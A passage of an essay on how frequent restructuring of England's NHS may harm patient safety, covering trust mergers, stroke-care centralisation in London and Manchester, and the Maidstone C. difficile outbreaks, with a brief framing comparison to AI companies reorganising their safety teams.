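# Repeated reorganisation as a safety hazard: the NHS record and the question it raises for AI companies

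## Why the NHS is reorganised so often and how that could harm patients

The National Health Service (NHS) in England provides tax-funded health care to the whole population. Since 1974 governments have repeatedly changed which bodies exist within it, what each is responsible for, or whom each answers to. Walshe (2010), in *Reorganisation of the NHS in England*, counted at least 15 major structural changes in three decades, or about one every two years. Smith, Walshe and Hunter (2001) had already given critics a word for this pattern in *The “redisorganisation” of the NHS*. Most of the criticism concerns wasted money and poor morale. It is harder to tell whether the reorganising has itself put patients in danger. A similar question arises for companies that build advanced AI, because they too merge, move and close the teams that check whether their systems are safe.

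### How the service is built

The NHS is a £200 billion service with over a million staff, according to *Why do politicians restructure the NHS?* by the King's Fund, a health think tank. Most patients use it through a hospital or a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor who works for the NHS as an independent contractor. Hospitals belong to NHS trusts, public bodies that each run one or more hospitals or other health services. Some trusts are foundation trusts, which Labour governments created in the 2000s to free hospitals from central control. Dayan (2018) found in *Lesson 5* that later national decisions had taken back much of that freedom.

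Trusts get most of their money from a commissioner, a local NHS body that plans and pays for the care of people in an area. Primary care trusts did this job until 2013 and clinical commissioning groups did it until 2022. Integrated care boards do it now. The regional tier above the commissioners consisted of strategic health authorities from 2002 to 2013 and now consists of seven regional offices of NHS England, the national body that has run the service day to day since 2013. The Department of Health and Social Care is above NHS England, and its Secretary of State answers to Parliament. Regulators work outside this chain. The main one is the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and GP practices.

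A warning about a dangerous ward can therefore go to the trust's own board, the commissioner that pays for the care, the region, a regulator or a minister. Most reorganisations have changed these supervising bodies and left the wards alone. Smith and colleagues noted that in 2001 the acute hospital trusts came through "relatively unscathed" while almost everything above them changed. If reorganisation harms patients, it probably does so more by disrupting the people who are supposed to notice when a surgeon's results are bad than by disrupting the surgeon's work.

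### Fifty years of changes

From 1948 to 1973 the NHS kept one structure, in which different bodies ran hospitals, community services and primary care. Wall, who ran the Bath Health District for 18 years, remembered its lines of authority as simple in *Icebergs and Deckchairs* (1999). But the Health Foundation's *Bringing NHS England back under closer political control* (2025) calls the same structure byzantine, with 388 hospital management committees, 147 local health authorities and 138 executive councils for primary care. Both sources say constant redesign began in the 1970s.

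The number of reorganisations since then depends on how big a change has to be to count. Dayan found at least ten in the twenty years to 2018. National bodies have also been short-lived. PoliticsHome's *Taking a chainsaw to NHS England* names eight that have gone in about three decades. It contrasts the UK Health Security Agency, which ministers set up during the Covid-19 pandemic, with Germany's Robert Koch Institute, which has been part of government since 1891. The table lists the main changes. Its 2006 figures come from Gubb's *Evidence suggests short-term effect of NHS redisorganisation are mostly negative* (2010), and its end date for the current changes comes from the Institute for Government, a think tank.

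| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Ministers bring hospital and community services together under 14 regional and 90 area health authorities, with about 200 district teams below | Health Foundation |
| 1982 | The division between areas that plan and districts that run services collapses | Wall |
| 1983–85 | General managers replace teams that decided by consensus; a management board starts work inside the health department | Health Foundation |
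| 1991 | An "internal market" begins: NHS trusts sell care, and health authorities and some GP practices buy it | Dayan |
| 1999 | Primary care groups, with GPs in the majority, start to commission care | Wall |
| 2000 | The NHS Management Executive goes, and one official heads both the department and the NHS | Health Foundation |
| 2001–02 | Regional offices and two thirds of health authorities go; new primary care trusts take over much of their work | Smith and colleagues |
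| 2006 | Mergers cut the number of primary care trusts from 302 to 152 | Gubb |
| 2012–13 | An Act of Parliament abolishes strategic health authorities and primary care trusts; NHS England and clinical commissioning groups begin | Dayan |
| 2016 | Two bodies that oversee trusts become NHS Improvement, which NHS England later absorbs | Dayan |
| 2020 | Ministers announce the abolition of Public Health England, the national public health agency, during the pandemic | PoliticsHome |
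| 2022 | Integrated care boards replace clinical commissioning groups; ministers gain new powers to direct NHS England | Health Foundation |
| 2025–27 | The government announces the abolition of NHS England in March 2025 and aims to finish by April 2027 | Institute for Government |

Several reorganisations in the table undo earlier ones. The Health Foundation attributes the cycle partly to tensions that no structure has settled: ministers answer for a service that needs some independence from them, central control conflicts with local control, and policy is hard to separate from management. The behaviour of the people at the top also tends to matter more than the legal structure. In *The risks of NHS reorganisation*, Edwards (2020) argued that each reorganisation helps lead to the next, because every new structure suits some places or tasks badly and tempts somebody to replace it.

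Politics also encourages reorganisation. A health secretary with a parliamentary majority can abolish a public body but cannot personally shorten a waiting list. The King's Fund observes that health secretaries seldom stay in post long enough to see the results of their changes. The official review of the 2022 Act was not due until October 2026, by which time the next health bill was already before Parliament.

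### The redisorganisation papers

Smith, Walshe and Hunter, three academics in health policy and management, wrote their editorial in the BMJ, a medical journal, during the changes of 2001–02. The government had consulted for six weeks and was pressing ahead before it had published the results. Smith and colleagues objected that ministers cited no research showing that the changes would help, and called the plan an "evidence free zone". They also thought the timing perverse. The government's NHS Plan required managers to redesign how care was delivered, which took new skills as well as time, and the reorganisation would use up that time.

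Their evidence came mainly from two surveys. Over 80% of GPs believed that the government could not achieve its plans in the time it had set, and more than three quarters of managers expected the reorganisation to delay the NHS Plan. The managers' answers worried the three academics more, because managers usually carry out policy whatever they think of it, and they had largely supported Labour's plans in 1997–98. But these were forecasts of delay, some from people whose own jobs were at stake, and nobody had measured harm to patients. As a remedy, the editorial proposed transferring the NHS to regional governments, on the Spanish or Swedish model, which would have been a far larger reorganisation than the one it criticised.

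The BMJ printed replies to the editorial in March 2002. Turner (2002), a consultant psychiatrist in east London, wrote in *The "redisorganisation" of the NHS* that he had worked through six reconfigurations in 15 years. In his experience, organisations needed at least two years to work out who does what, and then often brought back arrangements that had failed five years earlier. He also asked why nobody had studied the clinicians who had to keep services going meanwhile. Normand (2002), a health economist, had spent nine years on the board of a hospital that made radical improvements in waiting times and quality. He believed these were possible only because the hospital's surroundings were stable. Annabelle Mark, a professor of healthcare organisation, feared that disillusioned managers would leave and that GPs would lack the skills to do the managers' work. She cited Bristol, where children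 had died after heart surgery, as a warning of what happens when a hospital's leaders lack managerial skill. All three sympathised with the editorial and argued from experience or expectation.

Nine years after the first editorial, Walshe cited figures from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. It had identified more than 90 reorganisations of central government departments and agencies in the four years to 2009. It found cost data for 51 of them, which came to £780 million, and thought the true cost was substantially higher. Walshe used the same data to estimate that the proposed NHS reorganisation would cost £2–3 billion. He listed eight kinds of body that had commissioned care or run primary care over twenty years and found little evidence that any was better or worse than the others. He added that some people would blame the poor record of commissioning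 on the constant disruption rather than on any of the structures.

That last point is his best. If no structure lasted long enough for a fair trial, neither side can show that the structures failed or that they would have worked. Walshe's strongest claim is that reorganisation damages the performance of services, and in the editorial he supports it by citing other work. The audit figures establish the cost of reorganisations, mostly ones outside the health service.

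*A surrealistic mega-analysis of redisorganization theories* (Oxman, Sackett and colleagues, 2005) is often cited alongside serious work on reorganisation, but it is a spoof. The article, in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, takes the form of a systematic review, by a fictional firm called HARLOT, of 2,526 organisational theories and one empirical study. Oxman and colleagues admit that they made up most of it. They mock consultants who will not show that their advice works, theories that nobody can understand, and new leaders who reorganise on arrival and leave before the results come in. Their glossary defines "accordianization" as endless cycles of centralising and decentralising, with the NHS as the best example. Their closing joke makes the serious point that researchers need ethical approval to experiment on patients, while a minister or chief executive can run an uncontrolled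 experiment on a whole health service without it. The article's claim that regime change leads to reorganisation "roughly 99% of the time" should not be cited as a finding.

### Four routes from reorganisation to harm

None of these papers traces the damage from a reorganisation through to patients. It could reach them in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

Unclear responsibility is the most direct way that reorganisation could harm patients. When a safety problem arises, the people who could act on it each believe that it belongs to somebody else, or do not know that it is now theirs. Wall borrows a distinction from researchers at Brunel University between the organisation shown in its charts, the one each member of staff assumes exists, and the one an outside analyst finds. Reorganisation changes the chart in a day, but staff assumptions change much more slowly.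 An investigator could measure the gap between the two by asking staff separately who must act on a given kind of warning and comparing their answers. After an accident, the evidence of unclear responsibility would be a letter or a set of death figures that reached two or three bodies, none of which acted.

Organisational memory is the knowledge held in an organisation's staff, files and habits, including which problems are still unresolved. When a body closes, experienced people take redundancy and files go into storage. A hospital that the old body was watching closely may look ordinary to the new one. To show that this had happened, one would need a concern recorded before the change, no mention of it in the handover, and a successor that had to discover it again. High staff turnover alone would not show it, since a good handover can pass on what departing staff know. Gubb quotes an inquiry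 report on the notorious case of Stafford Hospital, which recorded complaints that the merger of local commissioners had left them short of capacity and "organisational memory".

Reorganisation can also leave managers with less time for patient safety. They have to apply for their own jobs, draw up new budgets, move offices and make colleagues redundant, and these tasks have deadlines that safety work often lacks. According to the King's Fund, one person interviewed by the Institute for Government estimated that senior staff at Public Health England spent 20% of their time on its abolition during some of the worst months of the pandemic. Diaries, board agendas and the dates of postponed inspections would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that safety work picked up again after the reorganisation. Dayan cites a study of this kind from the North East of England, where the 2012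 reforms slowed or halted a safety and efficiency programme at 10 of 14 trusts.

Change fatigue is exhaustion and passivity in staff who feel that too much change has been imposed on them. Smith and colleagues wrote of "reform fatigue" and helplessness among managers. A tired nurse or inspector may stop reporting problems, or may expect that the person who receives the report will soon be gone. Showing this would require surveying the same staff before and after a change and comparing their answers with what they did next, such as filing fewer incident reports or leaving. Heavy workloads and low pay also exhaust people, so a single survey taken afterwards cannot separate the causes.

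Serial restructuring, in which one reorganisation follows another before the first has settled, could make all four worse. How much worse depends largely on the interval between reorganisations. If Turner was right that an organisation needs two years to work out who does what, and Walshe was right that a major change came about every two years, parts of the service would hardly ever have been settled. Memory losses also compound. If, for illustration, staff pass on 80% of the open safety problems at each handover, one reorganisation loses a fifth of them and three in a row lose almost half. Staff who have seen three structures replaced also have good reason to wait for the fourth to be replaced rather than adapt to it.

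Frequent reorganisation could also do less harm than occasional reorganisation, because people may get better at it with practice and several small changes might disturb a service less than one very large one. Wall suspected that managers quietly welcomed continual change, which tended to raise their status and salaries. The harm seems to depend on whether the service has recovered before the next change begins, which a count of reorganisations does not show.

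### The case for reorganising

Supporters of reorganisation point out that leaving a bad structure alone also does harm. Before 1974, critics complained that the three parts of the NHS worked separately, although the same patient might need all of them. In 1983 Roy Griffiths, a supermarket executive whom the government had asked to review NHS management, found that nobody seemed to be in charge of hospitals. Hospitals then got general managers, and they still have them. The King's Fund gives the example of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether new medicines are worth their price. Without structural change, ministers would still be making those decisions.

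The main argument for the current changes is that they would remove duplication. The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* describes the government's view that local health bodies are overwhelmed by directives from "two centres", NHS England and the department. In *NHS England to be scrapped* (2025), the Nuffield Trust's chief executive said that removing the duplication made sense, but warned that the NHS's deeper problems would remain. Ministers also expect to save up to £1 billion a year, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). The King's Fund says it is not known whether past restructures delivered their savings, because ministers have had little reason to find out.

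The democratic argument is that ministers should have the power to fix the NHS because taxpayers fund it and voters blame ministers when it fails. This argument does not depend on efficiency. Smyth, in *Minister Smyth speech at the NHS Alliance Autumn Conference*, called accountability "the only way to win the public's trust". The argument can also be made on safety grounds. When the health secretary Alan Johnson wanted to remove the chief executive of the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, the head of the regulator for foundation trusts asked him what legal authority he had, since the power lay with the regulator. A structure that restricts an elected minister during a patient safety scandal is arguably a hazard in its own right. Johnson went ahead anyway, which fits the view of the NHS historian Timmins, in *Before the next bill lands*, that behaviour usually matters more than legislation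 and that ministers could have reset their relationship with NHS England without abolishing it.

Some supporters believe particular reforms have worked. When the coalition government proposed in 2010 to let GPs commission care, the economist Julian Le Grand told The Independent that market-oriented reforms had succeeded and that this was the way forward. According to Dayan, Le Grand and colleagues had reviewed the 1991 market and found only small measurable changes.

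### Why harm after a reorganisation may have another cause

Ministers tend to reorganise what they think is failing, which makes it hard to tell whether reorganisation itself harms patients. If weak organisations are the most likely to be merged or abolished, their successors may perform badly for the same reasons as their predecessors. A tight budget can lead a government to cut management and can leave wards short of nurses, so reorganisation and poor care may occur together without either causing the other. A new body may also investigate more thoroughly than the old one and find harm that was already there.

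If the NHS has a major reorganisation every two years, almost any disaster will have happened within two years of one. By itself, a recent reorganisation is therefore very little evidence that reorganising contributed to the disaster.

A comparison is more useful, and the 2006 changes happened to allow one because the government merged 222 primary care trusts and left 80 alone. Gubb, who worked at the think tank Civitas, had read that the merged trusts scored worse afterwards and wondered whether they had been worse to begin with. He looked up the ratings that the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, gave both groups before and after the mergers.

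| Share rated good or excellent | 2005/06 | 2006/07 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of services, merged trusts | 34% | 12% |
| Quality of services, trusts left alone | 35% | 39% |
| Use of resources, merged trusts | 5% | 4% |
| Use of resources, trusts left alone | 15% | 34% |

The two groups started almost level on quality, so earlier weakness does not easily explain why the merged trusts fell by 22 points while the others rose by four. The merged trusts took three years to catch up. They started well behind on use of resources, so that comparison is less reliable. The merged trusts were not chosen at random, and Gubb was writing to warn against the next reorganisation. The ratings measured how commissioners performed in a regulator's assessment and did not count injured patients. A body a few months old may also struggle to produce a year's worth of records for such an assessment.

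Health Policy Insight takes the sceptical view that clinicians carry on regardless and that structural change has had little or no effect on clinical practice. That may well be true for most patients in most years, but it does not cover the rare case where clinical practice has itself gone wrong and somebody outside the ward has to step in. Ratings averaged over hundreds of organisations could miss such a case entirely. To attribute it to a reorganisation, an investigator would have to find a particular warning that failed to reach anyone able to act, and show that it probably would have done so under the old structure.

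## What happened when hospitals merged and when stroke care was centralised

Gubb's comparison of merged and unmerged commissioners relied on a regulator's ratings. Hospital mergers make a better test, because hospitals record how long patients wait and how many of them die. There were also many mergers to study. *All pain and no gain?* (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues, 2003) counted 99 between NHS trusts from 1997 to 2001. A merger put two or more trusts under one board and one team of senior managers, but it could leave the wards much as they were. By contrast, the 2010 reorganisation of stroke care in London and Greater Manchester altered the care itself, because it changed which hospitals treated people in the first days after a stroke.

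### Nine mergers in London

Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues (2002), in *Process and impact of mergers of NHS trusts*, studied all nine trusts formed by mergers in London in 1998 and 1999. They read the consultation documents and interviewed officials at the health authorities, which paid for local care at the time. They then studied four of these trusts more closely. One ran acute hospitals, one ran mental health services and two ran community services such as district nursing. Two years after the mergers, they carried out 96 interviews there, split almost evenly between senior managers, people who ran or worked in particular services, and outsiders such as patients' representatives. They also compared the management costs of merged and unmerged trusts.

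Every consultation document promised savings, and most also said a bigger trust would find it easier to recruit specialists and protect small units. Some of these trusts were already in trouble before they merged, and in private, officials gave Protopsaltis and colleagues other reasons for the mergers. Some were a way to impose new managers on a trust the health authority thought was badly run, and a few trusts hoped somebody would write off their debts. The acute merger followed a long public campaign to stop one of the hospitals from closing.

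The trusts had expected to cut management costs by about £500,000 a year each, but they saved less. According to HSJ (2002), a magazine for health service managers, the average saving was £178,700 in the first year (36% of the target) and £346,800 in the second (69%). Even the full amount would have been small, since earlier British research had put typical savings of £200,000–£300,000 at less than 1% of a merged trust's budget.

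Meanwhile, the trusts fell behind on improving their services. Several interviewees told Protopsaltis and colleagues that the delay was more than 18 months. One community trust was late in developing intermediate care, which helps people who no longer need a hospital bed but cannot yet manage alone. At the acute trust, planned changes to pathology, emergency care and maternity had not happened after two years, and those departments still worked separately at each hospital. Some outlying community services went for months without enough management and took no part in discussions about local plans.

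The mental health trust's local services suffered least. Before the merger, the trust had put managers in each London borough in charge of these services, so the people running day-to-day care stayed the same when the board changed. Its inpatient wards did less well, and staff remained reluctant to share beds across the area.

The study's most direct evidence of patient harm comes from interviews with community health councils, which represented patients locally. Some council members believed that certain services had operated outside their legal framework during the merger and neglected routine checks of clinical standards. They reported mounting complaints, and longer waits at the acute trust that they thought were at least partly due to the merger. Senior managers gave a more favourable account than either the people below them or the outsiders. These are the opinions of people who had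 reasons to defend or resent the merger, and the interviews do not show how many patients were harmed. Interviewees also named some benefits, saying that clinicians in the mental health and community trusts learned from each other's practice, and that specialist services that had been scattered across several trusts came together and gained a higher profile.

Naomi Fulop, who led the research, told HSJ that managers were regaining control in the third year but that some service developments were by then as much as two and a half years late. Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues later gave one reason for the delays in *Changing organisations*. Staff who felt that another trust had taken over theirs were less willing to adopt its good practice, and spreading good practice was one aim of the mergers.

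The Commission for Health Improvement, then the regulator, had noticed something similar in its inspections. Its communications director said in HSJ (2002) that merging trusts quite commonly lost focus on clinical quality because the merger took up so much time, including that of clinicians with management duties. Nigel Edwards, then policy director of the NHS Confederation, which represents NHS organisations, agreed that trusts lost 18 months to two years to a merger. But he added that a number of these hospitals had merged because they had been "deeply dysfunctional for a long time", so the poor care may have preceded the mergers.

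### How much time repeated reorganisation could take

If each reorganisation sets work back by 18 months, the share of time a service spends disrupted is 18 months divided by the interval between reorganisations. The table also gives the share for a delay of two and a half years, the longest Fulop reported.

| Interval between reorganisations | Time disrupted if each costs 18 months | Time disrupted if each costs 30 months |
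|---|---|---|
| Six years | 25% | 42% |
| Three years | 50% | 83% |
| Two years | 75% | All of it, with a growing backlog |

This makes serial restructuring look very damaging, but the calculation depends on some generous assumptions. It treats every reorganisation as affecting the same service, whereas Walshe's figure of one major change every two years is for the whole of the NHS in England, and a given hospital or clinic may escape most of them. It also assumes that the setback is the same each time, though practice might shorten it and fatigue might lengthen it. The 18 months is itself an estimate by managers and others at four London trusts, who were recalling a difficult period.

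The calculation is also based on the assumption that a trust 18 months behind stopped work for 18 months and then resumed at full speed. A trust could fall equally far behind by working at half speed for three years. In that case, a service reorganised every two years would never return to full speed, but it would lose 50% of its work rather than 75%.

An 18-month delay to a new maternity plan also does not show that patients were harmed. Mothers use the old service in the meantime, which may be safe, and the plan might not have made care safer. The delay itself harms patients only if the postponed change would have protected them. Managers too busy to carry out the plan could also have been too busy to notice a dangerous ward, but the delay does not show that this happened.

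### What mergers did to waiting times, finances and care

*Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) used records from across England to test how hospital mergers affected patients. After winning the 1997 election, Labour wanted hospitals to cooperate rather than compete, and it used mergers to deal with hospitals that were missing financial or waiting-time targets. England had about 223 acute hospitals in 1997, and 112 of them had merged by 2006. ("Hospital" here means an acute trust, which may have several sites.) The typical local market went from seven hospitals to five.

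As Edwards noted, hospitals that merged may have been worse to begin with. Gaynor and colleagues got round part of this problem by looking at politics. British voters dislike hospital closures, so politicians in close contests have more reason to campaign against them than those with large majorities. Five days before the 2010 general election, a Labour health minister reversed the closure of a London hospital near a very marginal Labour seat. In the working paper *Can Governments Do It Better?* (2011), Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper showed that places Labour had won by less than five percentage points had about 10% more hospitals for their population than places with large majorities.

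Of two hospitals with similar finances, size and patients, one could therefore be merged and the other not because one was near a marginal seat. The closeness of the last election should not affect how well a hospital treats heart attacks, and marginal areas did not get extra hospital funding afterwards. Selection for merger was thus nearly random, but only among otherwise similar hospitals, since those that merged tended to be smaller and to serve poorer areas.

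Gaynor and colleagues therefore had to find similar hospitals to compare. For each year from 1997 to 2002, they estimated every hospital's chance of merging from its number of beds, its surplus or deficit, whether it was a teaching or specialist hospital, and the wages and death rates in its area. They matched each merging hospital with the three hospitals that had the most similar chance but never merged. They chose matches from outside the hospital's own area, in case the merger also affected its neighbours. After matching, the two groups looked similar on most of these measures, but about 8% of the constituencies around the merging hospitals were politically marginal, compared with 15% around their matches.

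They then followed the hospitals from before the merger to four years after it. For the period before, they added the partners' figures together as though they were already one hospital. The effect of merging in a given year is

(change in the merged hospitals since the starting year) − (change in the matched hospitals over the same period).

The subtraction removes the effect of changes that affected similar hospitals everywhere, such as a new national waiting-time policy. The starting year was two years before the government approved the merger, because public discussion of it might have unsettled staff well before the new trust opened. The main results cover about 43 merged trusts.

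| Outcome | Effect of merging, relative to matched hospitals |
|---|---|
| Admissions, staff and beds | Each about 11% lower by year four |
| Admissions per member of staff | No clear change |
| Spending on agency staff | Up by 1.15 percentage points as a share of spending by year four, from about 3.5% |
| Annual surplus or deficit | About £2.9 million worse by year four |
| Average wait for planned treatment | About 10% longer by year four |
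| Patients waiting more than 180 days | Up by 3.2 percentage points by year four |
| Deaths after a heart attack or broken hip | No clear change |
| Deaths after a stroke | About 7% higher in year two, no clear difference by year four |

The government merged hospitals partly to reduce their deficits, but the deficits grew. The hospitals shrank, but the number of patients treated per staff member did not rise, and temporary workers replaced some of the permanent staff who left. The finances were still getting worse when the study ended, so the damage was not just 18 months of upheaval followed by recovery.

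The longer waits probably have more to do with lost capacity than with distracted managers. In areas that had few hospitals to start with, mergers cut admissions by less, and the number of people waiting more than 180 days also rose by less. A merger that closes beds will lengthen queues even if the hospital is well managed. Most of the mergers changed the management and reduced the size of the hospital at the same time, which limits what the study can show about reorganisation itself.

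Stroke is the only condition for which care seems to have got worse. Before the mergers, about 28% of stroke patients at these hospitals died within 30 days, so a 7% increase is roughly two more deaths for every hundred patients. Stroke patients also returned to hospital more often within 28 days of going home. Gaynor and colleagues checked whether merged hospitals were getting sicker patients and found no sign of it, since the proportion aged 75 or over had fallen.

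Gaynor and colleagues tested seven clinical measures over six years, which produced 42 estimates. Chance alone would make about two of these look significant at the usual 5% level, and five did. All five concern stroke, which makes pure chance less likely, although bad results for the same illness in neighbouring years are not independent evidence. Readmissions had also started to rise before the hospitals merged. Preparing for the merger might have caused that, or stroke care at these hospitals might already have been getting worse for reasons that the matching missed. Gaynor and colleagues wrote, with suitable caution, that quality had not improved and that there was one indication of a fall.

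Propper concluded in *NHS hospital mergers* that merging was unlikely to be the best way to deal with a failing hospital. The results support this conclusion, but they do not show that mergers are generally dangerous, since most clinical measures did not change. The figures for heart attacks and hips give some support to sceptics who think that clinicians carry on as before.

Later research has not settled the matter. Mariani, Sisti and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of hospital mergers*, thought the literature on quality of care was still lacking, and Wissink, Schinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals*, called the European evidence ill defined. In Norway, over 90% of public hospitals merged at least once between 2000 and 2010, and researchers there have studied staff instead, as in *The effect of hospital mergers on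 long-term sickness absence among hospital employees*.

### Stroke care in London and Manchester

Until 2010, an ambulance in either city took a patient with a suspected stroke to the nearest emergency department. The patient might then go to a dedicated stroke ward or to a general one. This was a poor arrangement because patients do better on a ward with a specialist stroke team, and some need a clot-dissolving drug that doctors can give safely only after a brain scan and soon after the stroke.

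London chose eight of the 30 hospitals that had been treating acute stroke to run hyperacute stroke units. Planners picked the sites so that every Londoner would be within 30 minutes of one by ambulance. The units had specialist staff and scanners available at all hours, and they looked after every stroke patient for up to the first 72 hours. Patients who needed longer in hospital then moved to one of 24 stroke units, usually near their home. Five hospitals stopped treating acute stroke.

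Greater Manchester had intended to do much the same but scaled back its plan. People worried about long ambulance journeys and about getting patients back to their local hospitals, and some thought that the specialist centres were only for giving the clot-dissolving drug. The region settled on three specialist centres for patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms, and two of them closed at night and at weekends. All other patients went to one of ten district centres, and no hospital gave up stroke care.

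Morris, Hunter and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas on mortality*, compared changes in stroke deaths in London and Manchester after centralisation with changes in the rest of England. They used the records of 258,915 stroke patients from January 2008 to March 2012. They first used patients treated before the changes to estimate how the risk of death depended on age, sex, type of stroke, other illnesses, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. From this they calculated the expected number of deaths for each hospital in each quarter and subtracted it from the actual number. They then tested whether this difference had fallen more in London or Manchester than elsewhere. Before 2010, deaths in both cities followed the same trend as in the rest of the country, which makes the comparison more believable.

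A comparison of this kind was essential because stroke care was improving everywhere under a national strategy published in 2007. A simple before-and-after count would have overstated the effect of Manchester's later changes. In 2015 the city went back to something like its original plan, and deaths within 90 days fell from 22.7% of patients to 19.6%, a drop of 3.1 percentage points. In the rest of England outside London they fell from 23.3% to 21.3%. Two of Manchester's 3.1 points would therefore probably have come anyway, which leaves 1.1 points attributable to the reorganisation, or 1.3 after adjustment for the patients' characteristics. These figures come from *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019), which extended the study to March 2016.

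| | London, 2010 | Greater Manchester, 2010 | Greater Manchester, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients meant for a specialist unit | All | Those within four hours of symptoms | All |
| Patients treated in one | 93% | 39% | 86% |
| Deaths within 90 days, compared with the rest of England | 1.1 points lower | No significant difference | 1.3 points lower (borderline) |
| Time in hospital, compared with the rest of England | 1.4 days shorter | 2.0 days shorter | 1.5 days shorter |

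In London the reduction amounts to 168 fewer deaths in 21 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 316, so a benefit is fairly certain, though its size is unclear. The benefit also lasted, as Morris and colleagues found no significant change in London's adjusted death rate between the reorganisation and 2016.

London did better at first mainly because far more of its patients reached a specialist unit. Manchester's rules excluded anyone who arrived late, and the city did not always follow them. A local review found that 36% of patients who presented within four hours were not taken to one of the three centres. In London, ambulance crews took 98.7% of stroke patients to the right place in 2011–12. London's simple rules may have helped, since crews did not have to establish when the symptoms began or whether the unit was open. Patients in London were also more likely to get the recommended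 scans and assessments.

Manchester's second attempt supports this explanation. When the city opened its specialist units to all stroke patients and extended the hours of the two part-time ones, the share of patients treated in them rose to 86% and deaths appeared to fall. The citywide fall narrowly missed statistical significance and is based on only one year of data. The fall was clearer among patients treated in the specialist units, at 1.8 percentage points or about 69 deaths a year, but that figure excludes patients treated elsewhere.

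There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The hospital records did not show how severe each stroke was. They would also have left out any patient who died in the ambulance, although the average journey in London rose by only two minutes, from 14 to 16. Two members of the 2014 team declared that they had led stroke services in the cities they were assessing. The reorganisation also cost money. *Innovations in major system reconfiguration in England*, the research plan, refers to "significant extra financial investment", so some of the lives saved may be due to the additional staff and scanners rather than to putting them in fewer places.

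Some patients may also have lost out. Friebel, Hauck and Aylin (2017), in *Centralisation of acute stroke services in London*, looked separately at the trusts that were supposed to give up acute stroke care. These trusts withdrew only gradually, and two years later 15% of patients were still at trusts without a hyperacute unit. Deaths within seven and 30 days rose there, and fewer patients got brain scans or the clot-dissolving drug. Friebel and colleagues could not tell whether care had got worse or whether these trusts were now seeing more complicated patients. A change in patients is plausible, because ambulance crews were sending the obvious strokes to the specialist units. Morris and colleagues included patients from all of London's hospitals, so the overall benefit they found allows for any such deaths up to March 2012. But a hospital that is about to lose a service may neglect it while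 patients still use it, and an average for the whole city would not show that.

### Redesigning a service and merging managements

The stroke changes had some advantages that most mergers lacked, though this is not enough to conclude that reorganising clinical care saves lives and reorganising management wastes time. The stroke changes began with a clinical problem and a treatment that researchers had already shown to work. Planners could specify what should happen to a patient, including the length of the ambulance journey, and later count how often it did. The London trust mergers mostly began with deficits, weak managers or a threatened hospital, and their backers expected the new structure to lead to better care. Fulop, who also worked on the stroke studies, complained at a discussion organised by HSJ that the NHS too often took a "cart-before-horse approach" and chose a merger before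 deciding what it was for.

The Commission for Health Improvement drew a related distinction in 2002 between trusts that merged their management but not their services and trusts that also introduced the same procedures on every site. It thought only the second approach worked. On that view, the problem with the acute merger in Fulop's study was that it was incomplete. Patients had borne the disruption, but pathology, emergency care and maternity remained as separate as before.

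But clinical redesign can go badly too. Nottingham's two main hospitals had belonged to one trust since 2006, and in 2011 the trust put planned gynaecology on one site and emergency gynaecology on the other. *Evaluating the impact of the reconfiguration of gynaecology services* (Choo, Deb and colleagues, 2014) compared the year before with the year after. Emergency patients had shorter waits for investigations and spent less time on the ward, where a consultant was now on duty on weekdays. But cancelled operating sessions rose from about 44 to 82, and reported incidents involving medical equipment rose from 2 to 11, mostly because it was unavailable. Consultants became less satisfied with standards of care. The numbers are small and there was no comparison hospital, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Part of the motive was to save money and free up space for other services,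 so the case looks more like a typical merger than like London's stroke plan.

Stroke care in London was also unusually well suited to reorganisation. Stroke is common and often fatal, quick treatment matters, and hospitals in a big city are close enough together for an ambulance to drive past one to reach another. Few reorganisations of either kind could prevent 168 deaths. Morris and colleagues warned that their results might not apply in rural areas.

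The stroke figures also suggest how much harm an 18-month delay can do. London's reorganisation prevented about eight deaths a month. If a merger of the hospitals or the bodies planning the change had delayed it by 18 months, about 144 more people would have died, with a range of 16 to 271 given the uncertainty in the original estimate. Because stroke care would have been no worse than before, an investigator looking for patients harmed by the merger would probably have found none.

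## Deaths at two merged hospital trusts: Maidstone and Morecambe Bay

Official investigators work backwards from patients' deaths. They can trace one warning from office to office, but they look only at places where something went wrong. Two of their most detailed reports are about merged trusts. At Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells, in Kent, a gut infection was the main cause of about 90 deaths between 2004 and 2006. At Furness General Hospital, part of the Morecambe Bay trust in north-west England, mothers and babies died after poor maternity care.

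### Two outbreaks at Maidstone

Clostridium difficile is a bacterium that can inflame the gut badly enough to kill. Most people who fall ill are older patients whose antibiotics have destroyed the bacteria that normally keep it in check. It spreads through spores that survive alcohol gel, so staff have to isolate infected patients, wash their hands with soap and water, and clean wards thoroughly.

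According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into outbreaks of Clostridium difficile at Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells* (2007), the number of infected patients doubled in autumn 2005 and nobody noticed. This first outbreak affected 150 people. The trust recognised a second outbreak in April 2006, which affected 258 people by September, but took four months to open a ward solely for infected patients. It told the public in late June, after the local press had asked.

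The trust assured the Commission that the infection had definitely killed nobody between April 2004 and March 2006. The Commission's experts then read the notes of 50 patients who had caught it and died, and judged that it was definitely or probably the main cause of death in 13 cases (26%). Altogether, 345 infected patients died between April 2004 and September 2006. Applying the same rate to them gives about 90 such deaths, about 60 of them during the outbreaks. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 55 to 135.

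In 80% of the sample, the experts also found at least one fault in how staff had treated or monitored the infection. But the Commission warned against concluding that 90 people had died because of poor care. Some would have died of the infection even with the best care, and others would have died of something else.

### Who was in charge of infection control

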